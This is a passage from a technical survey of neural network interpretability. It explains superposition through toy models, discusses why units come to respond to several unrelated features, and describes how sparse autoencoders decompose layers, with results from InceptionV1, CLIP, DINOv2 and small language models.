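The ReLU removes the two negative numbers, which leaves false signals of 0.31 for the two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 removes those too, but also reduces feature 1 to 0.69. The network can correct this by making the directions longer. With a length of about 1.2, every overlap grows by a factor of 1.45, and a bias of −0.45 then gives the correct output, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

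However, it is exactly right only at full strength. The same settings turn a strength of 0.5 into 0.28 and anything below 0.31 into zero, so the best bias balances removing interference against keeping weak signals.

To see why sparsity matters, let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. If p is small, almost every input that contains anything contains just one feature. The expected error per input for different layouts is then roughly:

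| Layout | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Two features on their own axes, three dropped | 1.00p |
| Four features in two opposite pairs, one dropped | 0.33p |
| Pentagon with no bias | 0.32p |
| Pentagon with squared length 1.2 and bias −0.2 | 0.09p |

So the pentagon easily beats giving two features a dimension each, but it fails badly when the wrong features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, a pentagon with no biases and directions of length 1 returns (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0), where the strongest signal is for feature 2, which is absent. If all five features are at full strength, their directions cancel and h is zero.

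Sparse features make the trade worthwhile because the gain from representing extra features is proportional to p, while the chance that two given features coincide is proportional to p². At p = 0.05, about 10% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, compared with about 2% at p = 0.01.

Trained networks behaved as this reasoning predicts. In another run, where the five features differed in importance, the network represented only the two most important when features were always active. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also tested two features in a single dimension, and found abrupt boundaries between ignoring a feature, giving it the whole dimension and making it share the dimension with the other feature.

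They then varied which features occurred together. Features that often coincided tended to get directions at right angles, while mutually exclusive ones tended to get opposite directions. So the groupings are not random, even when the features are unrelated in meaning. Networks trained on the same data could end up with similar mixtures, so finding the same odd unit in several networks wouldn't show that the features it responds to are related.

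### From directions to units

The toy model described so far has no privileged basis, so it can't tell us whether units will be clean or mixed. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They used ten features and five units, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before it. At each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

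| Chance that a feature is active | What the five units do |
|---|---|
| About 50% or more | Each unit responds to one feature |
| About 20–50% | Three units have one feature each; two units share three features |
| 15% | Two units have one feature each; three units share five features |
| 12% | One unit has one feature; four units share six features |
| About 5–8% | All five units are mixed and share eight features |
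| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of units |

In the last row, five units form ten different pairs, one for each of the ten features. Each unit belongs to four pairs, so it responds to four features. Someone inspecting one unit alone would see four unrelated triggers, but a later layer can distinguish the features by combining the outputs of two units.

In the middle rows, some units are clean and others are mixed. Clean units such as the curve detectors are therefore compatible with superposition, because an important or common feature may well have its own unit.

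A weakness of this experiment is that the task is only to copy the input, so the hidden ReLU does nothing useful. Elhage and colleagues found that the trained networks bypassed it whenever possible. Networks with hidden biases, for example, learned positive ones, which kept the units in the range where a ReLU leaves numbers unchanged.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also trained networks on a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute values of inputs between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this normally takes two units per feature, and a network with three features and six units used this method. With sparse enough features, networks could also compute absolute values in superposition. This is the toy result most relevant to real networks, which have to compute new features as well as pass old ones along.

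### Why storing features is easier than computing with them

Two dimensions are cramped, but large spaces have a great deal of room for directions that are almost at right angles. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is only 0.016 when d is 4,096. The chance that they overlap by more than some limit ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). A set of N directions has about N²/2 pairs, so we can expect to find a set with no overlap above ε as long as N is below about

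e^(dε²/4)

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this allows about 28,000 directions. Raising ε to 0.2 allows about 6 × 10¹⁷.

These enormous numbers can be misleading because they concern only one pair at a time. If k features are active at once, their overlaps with another direction add up to roughly √(k/d). A hundred active features in 4,096 dimensions would produce a typical false signal of about 0.16. The practical limit therefore depends more on how many features are active together than on how many exist. Klindt and colleagues draw on compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. By its standard results, the number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of n grows roughly in proportion to k log(n/k).

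Recovering features in this sense usually involves searching for the sparsest combination that explains the measurements. A unit in the next layer can't do this search because it only takes one weighted sum and applies one nonlinear function. A feature may therefore be present in a layer in principle but too noisy for the next layer to use. Errors also pass into later layers, where they can add up.

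A layer's weights also limit how many new features it can compute, because they determine its functions and each weight can hold only a limited amount of information. So although the number of directions can grow exponentially with the layer's width, the number of separately learned functions can't.

Braun and others published a toy network in 2025 that became a prominent example of computation in superposition. It seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 units, and its error was lower than if it had computed 50 of them and ignored the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage instead to a noisy residual stream, which in effect added unintended mixtures of the inputs to the target outputs. The network reduced its error by reproducing these mixtures. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when there was none,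 and the fuller account of the work reports that a random symmetric mixture produced almost the same results. Computation in superposition may still be possible, but a low loss can easily be mistaken for evidence of it.

Recalling facts may be a more favourable case. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat a fact as a link between a key vector (for "France", say) and a value vector (for "Paris"). An MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other. They choose the input weights of a gated MLP at random, then calculate the output weights from the keys and values, without training. To store F facts, their MLP needs a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. A unit in a large model has thousands of weights, so facts could greatly outnumber units.

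The input weights in this construction are random, so no single unit represents a fact. Whether this is superposition depends on whether each fact counts as a feature. The construction also shows only what an MLP can do. In the trained models that Shone and Dunlap studied, facts were also spread over many units, but those units generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the arrangement seems much less arbitrary.

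### Mixed units when there is room to spare

Superposition explains polysemantic units by a layer having more features to represent than units. However, a unit can also come to carry several features when the layer has enough units for all of them, and the right way to decompose the layer depends on which explanation is correct.

#### Chance

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, describes how one unit can come to carry several features by accident. A network's weights start out random, so each feature happens to match one unit slightly better than the others. If something in training favours sparse activations, that unit ends up as the only one representing the feature. If two unrelated features happen to match the same unit best at the start, it may end up representing both.

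The report uses a toy network much like the one above, but with a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations. For feature i, training increases each weight in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same constant rate λ. Leaving out constant factors, weights larger than

λ / (1 − |Wᵢ|²)

grow and smaller ones shrink. As the large weights grow, |Wᵢ|² approaches 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight is left.

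Two features can share a unit if their weights have opposite signs. One feature then makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative, and the ReLU at the output removes the interference between them. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them can't stay in that unit.

With n features and m units, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of starting on the same unit and then an even chance of having opposite signs, so we should expect about n²/(4m) mixed units. This estimate fitted the experiments well. For 1,000 features and 4,000 units, it gives about 60 mixed units, even though there are enough units to give each feature its own and leave 3,000 empty. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 250,000 units.

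Looking at each unit's positive and negative activations separately, as Cammarata does with poles, would be enough to separate the features in this toy network, so a larger dictionary of directions would be unnecessary. The report also suggests an untested way to repair a mixed unit: copy it, halve the output weights of both copies, add a little noise to their input weights and continue training in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

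The result depends on some convenient assumptions. Every training input contained exactly one feature, so the two features on a unit never occurred together. A reader of the report predicted that letting them coincide would greatly reduce the mixing, perhaps to zero. The reply was that unrelated features rarely coincide in real data either. That is reasonable, but nobody had measured how rarely they must coincide for the mixing to persist. Few networks are trained with this kind of penalty on activations, so it is unclear how often the process happens in practice.

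#### Features that don't line up with the units

Even if a layer has no more features than units, and the features are at right angles to each other, their directions may not line up with the unit axes. A privileged basis encourages features to align with units, but this pressure can be weak. If two features rarely occur together, a ReLU rarely receives both at once, so giving them separate units makes little difference to the loss.

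Sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture. To multiply two numbers, a network can use

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

and build each square from ReLU units that take in x + y or x − y. Someone who varied x and y separately would find that these units respond to both, and might call them polysemantic. In fact there are only two dimensions to describe, and x + y and x − y are sensible ways to describe them.

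If this is why units look mixed, the remedy is to rotate the axes. No more directions are needed than there are units, so methods that look for a set of that size should work. A dictionary many times larger could split a single feature into several.

#### Features that aren't directions

A network may also represent some things in a way that doesn't add up like vectors. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tested this with steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. If a vector's direction stands for a feature and its length for the feature's intensity, a longer vector should produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt instead found one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different lengths, and pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered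 towards an unrelated one.

A deliberate search produced these vectors, so they show more about what a model can be made to do than about how it normally represents things. They still give reason to doubt that directions have fixed meanings. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer as a sum of directions, so it could miss a nonlinear feature or split it into pieces that look like separate features. Studying single units instead wouldn't necessarily help, since a unit is a direction too.

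#### Codes

In the most awkward case, a layer stores information as a code. Ten units that are each on or off can distinguish 1,024 items by giving every item a ten-digit binary number. Each unit is on for half of the items, and those items need not have anything in common. A dictionary with a separate element for each of the 1,024 combinations would be little better than a list of the items. Working out the rule that assigns the codes, if there is one, would be more useful.

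Some of the codes theorists have constructed need such precise weights that ordinary training is unlikely to find them. Simple codes are more plausible. The toy network that gave each feature a pair of units used a simple code, so the distinction between codes and superposition isn't very sharp.

### Does superposition belong in the residual stream?

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer compresses features through something like superposition in its residual stream, but not in its MLP units. The claim is about well-trained networks close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features. Linsefors gives four reasons.

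I think the strongest objection to the idea that one unit carries several features is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the hidden layers do. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 units, and they all write to a stream with 4,096 coordinates. That is 112 units per coordinate, so their output directions have to overlap. Each hidden layer is wider than the stream and has to hold only its own results. This makes a good case for compression in the stream. It also shows that the hidden units are under less pressure to carry several features, but some pressure could remain, because a network might have uses for more than 459,000 functions.

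Another reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If features already interfere in the stream, units that also mixed features would pass on even more interference to the next layer. The failure of the 100-functions example fits this argument. But the absolute-value networks did compute in superposition, so the noise doesn't always prevent it. Those networks had only one hidden layer, though, and the experimenters could make the features as sparse as they liked. Whether a model with dozens of layers could tolerate the noise depends on how many features are active at once, which nobody knows.

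Linsefors also thinks that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile, because a unit that cleans up noise can't be used to compute something else. But the pentagon shows that some correction is possible without additional units, since a negative bias removes small interference. The bias also removed weak signals there, and that loss may or may not matter in a language model.

The fourth reason is empirical: VPD, a method that breaks a network's weights into simpler parts, found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are units. If those parts are the network's real mechanisms, there were enough units for each to have its own. The count could be too low if VPD misses rarely used mechanisms, which superposition should affect most. Even an accurate low count wouldn't guarantee that each unit carries only one feature, because the parts might not line up with individual units or might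 share units by chance.

The argument is much more convincing as a reason to expect superposition in the residual stream first than as evidence that the MLP units have none. If it is right, learned dictionaries make the most sense for the residual stream, and researchers could read the MLPs one unit at a time. Interference in the stream might also explain why units with a clear pattern at high activations respond to a mix of things at low ones, because a unit that reads a noisy stream will pick up faint signals from unrelated features.

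### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

The toy models show that superposition is possible, and that ordinary training can produce it when a network has more useful features than dimensions, the features are sparse, and a nonlinear function can remove small interference. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Sparsity is the obvious condition to check, but researchers can directly measure only how many units are active, not how many features are. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested in a Qwen model and raised its loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai points out that this left out a block of units that is always on, and that the model keeps about 18% of activations under the same rule once those are counted. We would expect such low shares if each token involved few features and each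 feature had its own unit. But counting active units can't distinguish this case from one where each feature uses several units, as in the toy network with pairs, and even fewer features are active.

Another limitation of the basic toy model is that all its features are equally similar to one another. A network with too few units to represent sports cars and vans separately could merge them into one unit for cars, which would do little harm if later layers mostly treat them alike. The toy model cannot do this without a penalty, because its loss measures how well each feature is reconstructed separately. If two features never occur together, merging them would make the model output both whenever either is present, so giving them opposite directions produces a lower loss.

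Cammarata reports merging in smaller versions of the retrained InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues saw some merging in their toy networks, but only between features that always occurred together, when the network kept their sum and discarded their difference. A fairer test would be to train a network on artificial data in which some features are related and can stand in for one another, and see whether it merges the related features or packs in unrelated ones when it runs out of room.

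## How a sparse autoencoder decomposes a layer, and what it has found

If a layer represents more features than it has units, rotating its axes can't give each feature its own axis, because a rotation gives only as many axes as there are units. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small, separate network that learns a larger set of directions, called a dictionary, from the layer's activations. Researchers run many inputs through the original network, save the layer's activation vectors, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few directions in the dictionary.

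The idea comes from sparse coding. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary of small patterns from natural photographs, so that adding up a few of them would reproduce any patch of a photograph. As Barez and colleagues recount, the results matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. An SAE learns such a dictionary from activation vectors. Older methods searched for the best combination of patterns separately for every input, which is too slow for billions of activation vectors, so an SAE learns to estimate the combination in a single step.

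### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let a be an activation vector with n entries, and let the dictionary have m elements. The encoder turns a into a list of m numbers, f₁ to fₘ, which say how active each element is:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(a − b) + c)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the elements' directions, d₁ to dₘ, in those amounts:

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here Wₑ is a matrix of weights and b and c are constant vectors. Training adjusts all of these, along with the directions, to reduce

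L = |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Penalising the number of active elements would be more direct, but that number doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so the training procedure can't use it to determine which way to adjust the weights.

In the standard version, every direction has length 1. Without this rule, the SAE could halve all its activations and double the length of its directions. This would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector or the number of active elements.

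The dictionary is usually larger than the layer, often by a factor of 2 to 64. When it is, there are normally many ways to write the same activation vector as a sum of dictionary elements, and the sparsity penalty makes one of them preferable to the others.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried training the original network with sparse activations, so that it wouldn't need decomposing afterwards, but the units still responded to several things. They explain why using a network that has one on-off unit and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the unit fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens,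 for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Mixing two features in the unit therefore gives better predictions. An SAE's objective, squared reconstruction error, doesn't create this particular incentive.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units and the network uses three features. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1), and C has (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. Unit 1 responds to A and C, and unit 2 responds to B and C, so neither responds only to C. As long as C is sometimes strong, the top examples for unit 1 will be a mixture of A and C, and those for unit 2 a mixture of B and C.

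Now suppose an SAE has learned all three directions, with b set to zero, and receives the activation vector (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the vector in two ways:

| Active elements | Rebuilt vector | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| C at 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| A at 0.71 and B at 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) | about 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, so they differ only in the penalty, which is λ for C alone and 1.41λ for A and B together. Training therefore favours C alone. The lower penalty also explains how the SAE could find C's direction. If it had elements for only A and B, the penalty would be 1.41λ each time C appeared at full strength, and adding an element along the diagonal would reduce that to λ.

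This choice is wrong when A and B occur together, each at a strength of 0.71. The activation vector is then the same, so the SAE still represents it as C, which is absent. No method could distinguish the two cases from this vector alone. But if each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, C occurs without the others about a hundred times as often as A and B occur together without C, so C is a good guess.

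However, using C gives a lower penalty even when A and B often occur together, and also when their strengths differ. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.5, the vector is (1, 0.5). The true description, using A and B, has a penalty of 1.5λ, while A at 0.5 plus C at 0.71 gives the same vector with a penalty of 1.21λ. With these directions, the lowest-penalty description of any mixture of A and B includes C. An SAE can even learn an element for a common combination when the network has no separate feature for it. Control tests check for this fault, among others.

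The encoder is also limited because it computes each element's activation from a single weighted sum and a ReLU. Suppose the element for C has to stay off whenever A or B appears alone at a strength of up to 1. Its weighted sum must then be zero or less at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and therefore also at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which is C at a strength of 0.71. So the element can detect C at that strength or below only if it also fires for A or B alone. A separate search for the combination of elements with the lowest sparsity penalty would find C at any strength.

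Bricken and colleagues chose the simpler encoder anyway. It scales to very large datasets, and they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network's later layers can't access.

These three directions are unusually close together. Large layers have room for many directions that are almost at right angles to each other, which makes both problems milder.

### Keeping only the k largest activations

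The penalty also makes SAEs underestimate how strongly an element is present, an effect called shrinkage. If C is present at strength 1 and the SAE sets its element to f, the loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE reports 0.9 instead of 1.

A TopK SAE avoids this by removing the penalty. It computes the weighted sum for every element, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to reduce the reconstruction error. In the example with k = 1, element C rebuilds (0.71, 0.71) exactly and keeps its full strength of 1, while A or B alone would leave a squared error of 0.5. But with k = 2, A and B together also rebuild the vector exactly, and the loss does not favour C. The result depends on how well k suits the number of features present, which nobody knows in advance and which varies between inputs. Barez and colleagues report that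 common values of k range from 32 to 150.

Researchers have developed several other versions:

- BatchTopK SAEs share the budget across a batch of inputs. For 100 inputs and k = 20, they keep the 2,000 largest activations, so a complicated input can use more than 20 elements and a simple one fewer.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each element. An activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero.
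- Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide whether an element is active and another to decide how strongly.
- Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, have to rebuild the vector several times, first from a small group of elements and then from larger groups that include it. This encourages the smallest group to cover the most general patterns.

Barez and colleagues conclude that no version of the SAE is best for every purpose, and that better reconstruction at the same sparsity doesn't reliably make one more useful in practice.

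Many elements may also never become active. These dead elements can make up 10–50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, cites a dictionary of 34 million elements in which only 12 million were alive. One remedy is to reset dead elements during training to match activation vectors that the SAE reconstructs poorly.

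It is hard to tell whether an SAE has worked. A low reconstruction error isn't enough, because an SAE can achieve it by using hundreds of elements at once. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single measure, so they inspected the elements, checked how often each was active, measured the reconstruction error and tested the method on toy models whose features they already knew.

### How to find out what an element means

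An SAE produces a numbered list of unnamed directions. Researchers still have to work out what each one responds to, using the same tools they use for units. An SAE therefore complements visualisation by providing a different set of directions to visualise.

The simplest method is to sort real inputs by the element's activation fᵢ. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, divided the range between zero and each element's highest activation into ten equal intervals and looked at random examples from each. Sampling the whole range guards against a problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where the top examples alone suggested a misleading theme.

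Activation maximisation works as before, with fᵢ in place of a unit's activation. *SALVE* (2025) uses it on image networks. For language models, *ADAPT* (2026) searches for prompts that strongly activate an element, instead of looking through existing text.

#### When the brightest patch is the wrong place to look

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Researchers often illustrate an element by marking the patches where it is most active. This works if the element responds to what is in the patch. But attention moves information between patches, so a patch in one corner can carry information about something elsewhere in the image.

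*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) gives an example from CLIP. One element, which the paper calls "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. Tracing that activation back through the network to the input showed that a pile of spilled pills was responsible. The element fired only when spilled pills and a frowning face appeared together, and neither was visible in the patch where it was most active.

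They tested this approach by starting with a blank image and adding patches from the original one at a time. Adding the patches with the most influence restored an element's activation much faster than adding the patches where it was most active. Among the first 100 elements at each layer, they found few before layer 9 that were active in a different place from the patches that caused the activation, compared with about 14% at layer 22. These counts depended on a person's judgement, but the pattern makes sense because information has had more layers in which to mix across the image by that point.

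#### Adding an element to a blank image

Another way to interpret an element is to add it to the network and see what happens. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used models that combine an image encoder with a language model. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 elements on the image encoders. To interpret element i, they gave the model a plain white image and steered it by adding the element's direction to the residual stream r at every position in one layer of the encoder:

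r′ = r + αdᵢ

Here α sets the strength of the change. They then asked the language model to describe the image.

Steering can separate things that usually appear together. For one element, the top images led to the explanation "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 elements on which the two methods' scores differed most. When the explanations came from top images with heatmaps showing where the element was active, 125 named an animal although the element responded to the background. None of the explanations from steering made this mistake. The share is probably lower across the whole dictionary, because they chose these elements for the disagreement between the methods.

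Overall, steering alone gave worse explanations than the top five images with heatmaps. To test an explanation, the researchers had an image generator draw pictures from it and measured how often these activated the element more than random photographs did, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For the encoder of Gemma 3, a Google model, the figure was about 68% with steering alone, 79% with the top five images and heatmaps, and 84% when the researchers steered the model while showing it those images.

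Steering shows an element's effect on later layers, while top images show what activates it. A researcher could steer just as easily along a unit's column of output weights, so successful steering doesn't by itself show that SAE elements are better than units.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained SAEs on the five early layers of InceptionV1, the network where the argument over mixed units began. Each SAE had two to eight times as many features as the set of units it decomposed, and trained on 5 billion activation vectors. Much of a typical photograph is background that barely activates these layers, so Gorton sampled positions with strong activations more often.

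The known curve detectors in layer 3b did not cover some angles. Gorton used the same kind of computer-drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used to test the units, and found elements that closely matched the known detectors and others that responded to curves at the missing angles.

Some unclear units also split into more specific elements:

- Unit 44 in an early layer, which previous researchers had been unable to categorise, contributed to separate elements for brightness gradients at different angles, contrasts of colour and other simple patterns.
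- Unit 376 in layer 3b, which responded to boundaries but preferred fur on one side, split into an element for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur.
- Unit 359 in layer 3b, which responded to curves at two very different angles, split mainly into an element for each curve and a third element that still responded to both.

Gorton suspected that the third element for unit 359, the double-curve element, was a fault in the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. In these, the double-curve element activated less and the two single-curve elements activated more. This supports the idea that the unit mixes two separate features, but it also shows that the decomposition depends on the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

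The missing curve detectors may not be features that the network uses. A curve at an angle between two existing detectors presumably excites both of them a little. As with A, B and C, using one element for that angle is sparser than using two for its neighbours, so an SAE has a reason to add it even if the network never treats the angle separately. The new elements certainly describe the layer's activations well, but showing that the network uses them as features would require finding later units whose weights single out those directions.

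Gorton described the work as an early report and presented examples, but did not measure how many dictionary elements were equally clear. The SAEs for the last two layers also covered only one branch of each layer, a group of units with the same filter size. When Gorton later trained an SAE on all the branches of layer 3b together, many features were spread across branches. Even the element most concentrated in the original branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The individual examples are still valid, but the first SAEs must have missed features that combine units from different branches.

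### From 512 units to thousands of elements

Bricken and colleagues decomposed a language model with a single layer and 512 hidden MLP units. A model this small isn't very capable, but researchers can calculate fairly directly how each dictionary element affects its predictions. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 elements, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. They used the hidden activations after the ReLU, so they were comparing dictionary elements with units in a privileged basis.

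Element 3450 in this dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the element is active. This share rises to 98% among activations above 5 and falls to 25% among the weakest, so weak activations are much less specific than strong ones, as with the curve detectors. The element misses some Arabic text, such as certain uses of the prefix "al-", but another element for Arabic script fires in exactly those places.

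Bricken and colleagues then checked whether the element affected the model's output. When they set it to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its highest observed value and gave the model a list of numbers to continue, the model wrote Arabic script instead. The SAE had learned only from activations, not from the model's predictions, so these effects are good evidence that the element is more than a pattern in the data.

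They also checked whether the SAE had just rediscovered a unit. They searched the top 20 examples of every unit for Arabic script and found only one example, from a single unit. The element's direction combined at least 27 units with weights of 0.1 or more in magnitude, and the unit whose activations best matched the element's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone reading the units one at a time would almost certainly have missed this element.

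A second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start, had an element that correlated with this one at 0.91. That is encouraging, though control tests have shown that SAEs can decompose even the same network in different ways.

The Arabic element shows that an SAE can find a clear, causally relevant direction that isn't visible in single units, but not how common such directions are. Bricken and colleagues chose it and a few others, including one for DNA sequences, partly because a program can easily check whether a text contains Arabic letters or long strings of A, C, G and T. For the whole dictionary, they relied on other evidence, including human ratings, in which elements scored higher than units.

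### A score for how similar the top images are

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, replaced the ratings with a formula. Their MonoSemanticity score measures whether the images that activate an element resemble each other. For each pair of images n and m, a separate image model called DINOv2 supplies a similarity sₙₘ between −1 and 1. The element's activations are rescaled so that the lowest over the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If ãₙ is the rescaled activation for image n, the score is

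MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

where both sums cover every pair of different images.

Suppose an element has an activation of 1 for each of two parrots and 0.5 for a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. The top of the fraction is 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1 and the bottom is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the score is 0.5. If the ruler didn't activate the element, the score would be 0.9.

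Pach and colleagues compared SAE elements with the original units at five points in CLIP. The best unit scored 0.01 at every point. The best SAE element scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the point and the type and size of SAE. Even when the dictionary was no larger than the layer, about 90% of the elements scored better than the units, so some of the benefit comes from sparsity itself rather than from having more directions.

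They also showed people the top 16 images for two units or elements and asked which set was more alike and focused on the same thing. In 1,000 comparisons, the majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was close to chance when the two scores were nearly equal, and reached 100% when they were furthest apart.

The gap between 0.01 and 1.00 makes units look much worse than they may be, for three reasons.

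The "units" here are coordinates of CLIP's residual stream or final output, not hidden units in its MLPs, so this is closer to comparing SAE elements with arbitrary directions.

The score also penalises anything that is active on most images. A residual-stream coordinate can be positive or negative, so after rescaling, a typical image may get a value near 0.5. Suppose koalas make up 1% of the images, pairs of koala images have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of zero. A coordinate with a rescaled activation of 1 for koalas and 0.5 for everything else scores about 0.0004, although its top images are all koalas. An SAE element that responds to the same koalas and is zero elsewhere scores 0.9. That difference matters if we care about an element's whole range of activations, but it is weak evidence of how clear the top images are.

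Finally, comparing the best scores favours large dictionaries. An element can reach 1.00 if it fires for only two almost identical images, and a dictionary 64 times as large is much more likely to contain one. In the paper's preprint, scores across the whole dictionary rose as the dictionary grew to four times the size of the layer, then fell. The preprint also reports that the SAE accounted for less of the variation in the activation vectors when fewer elements were active, with 31.3% for one active element per image, 66.8% for 20 and 74.9% for 50.

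Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the score doesn't agree with a different measure of readability. They trained SAEs on image patches in 27 combinations of SAE type, image model and dataset. For each element they tested, a language model read written descriptions of patches along with the element's activations, guessed what the element responded to, and used that guess to predict its activations on other patches. Their readability score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

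All 27 SAEs rebuilt their activation vectors well, accounting for at least 89% of the variation. But their average readability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43, and their average MonoSemanticity scores from 0.0004 to 0.106. The two scores didn't correlate. The sparsest type of SAE, with about 0.8% of its elements active on a patch, had some of the best readability scores and the worst MonoSemanticity scores.

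The study suggests that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee readable elements, and that the choice of measure can change which SAE looks best. Its low numbers don't show that SAE elements in image models are generally unreadable. One type of SAE in the study was hardly sparse, with about half its elements active at once. The written descriptions also lose visual detail, so a clear element could get a low readability score. Chiaburu and colleagues checked their measure against people's answers and found a correlation of 0.62, but with only 14 images the plausible range ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

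### Testing an element by changing it

An explanation of an element also makes predictions about what should happen if we change it. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, set out a procedure for testing these predictions:

1. Use the SAE to encode the activation vector a and rebuild it as â.
2. Record the error, e = a − â.
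3. Change the activation of the chosen element from fᵢ to a new value, fᵢ′.
4. Rebuild the vector with the new value and add the error back.
5. Pass the result through the rest of the network and compare the output with the original.

Adding the error back matters because no SAE rebuilds the vector perfectly. Without this step, the output could change simply because the SAE had lost information. With it, everything cancels except the intended change:

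a′ = a + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ

Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 elements on a late layer of CLIP, and trained a simple classifier to identify birds from CLIP's activations. They selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found an element whose top patches showed blue feathers on various birds. When they reduced this element's activation, the classifier's answer changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. The new answer is more informative than the loss of the old one, because many kinds of damage could stop the classifier from recognising a blue jay, but few would make it choose a similar bird that isn't blue.

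A similar test on DINOv2 used a classifier that labels each patch of a scene. Suppressing an element for sand across all patches changed the label of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" or "water" but left other labels almost unchanged.

Stevens and colleagues also used SAEs to compare CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP had an element that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest element they found for DINOv2 responded to some of the Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most in a large photograph collection were of lamps. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on images paired with text. That is plausible, but the absence of a "Brazil" element from one dictionary is weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks the concept. DINOv2 could represent it in a way that this SAE didn't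 capture, perhaps across several elements.

The blue jay and the beach are individual cases that the researchers found by exploring the elements by hand. They show that changing an SAE element can have a specific effect that can be predicted from its top patches. Testing whether elements are better than units in this respect would require changing many elements, units and random directions in the same way and counting how often the predictions are correct.

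## Other ways to decompose a representation

Sparse autoencoders assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set. Other methods make different assumptions, so they can resolve different kinds of ambiguity. Some find fewer directions than there are units, others keep the units but separate the contexts in which they fire, and several decompose the network's computation instead of its activations.

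### Fewer directions than units

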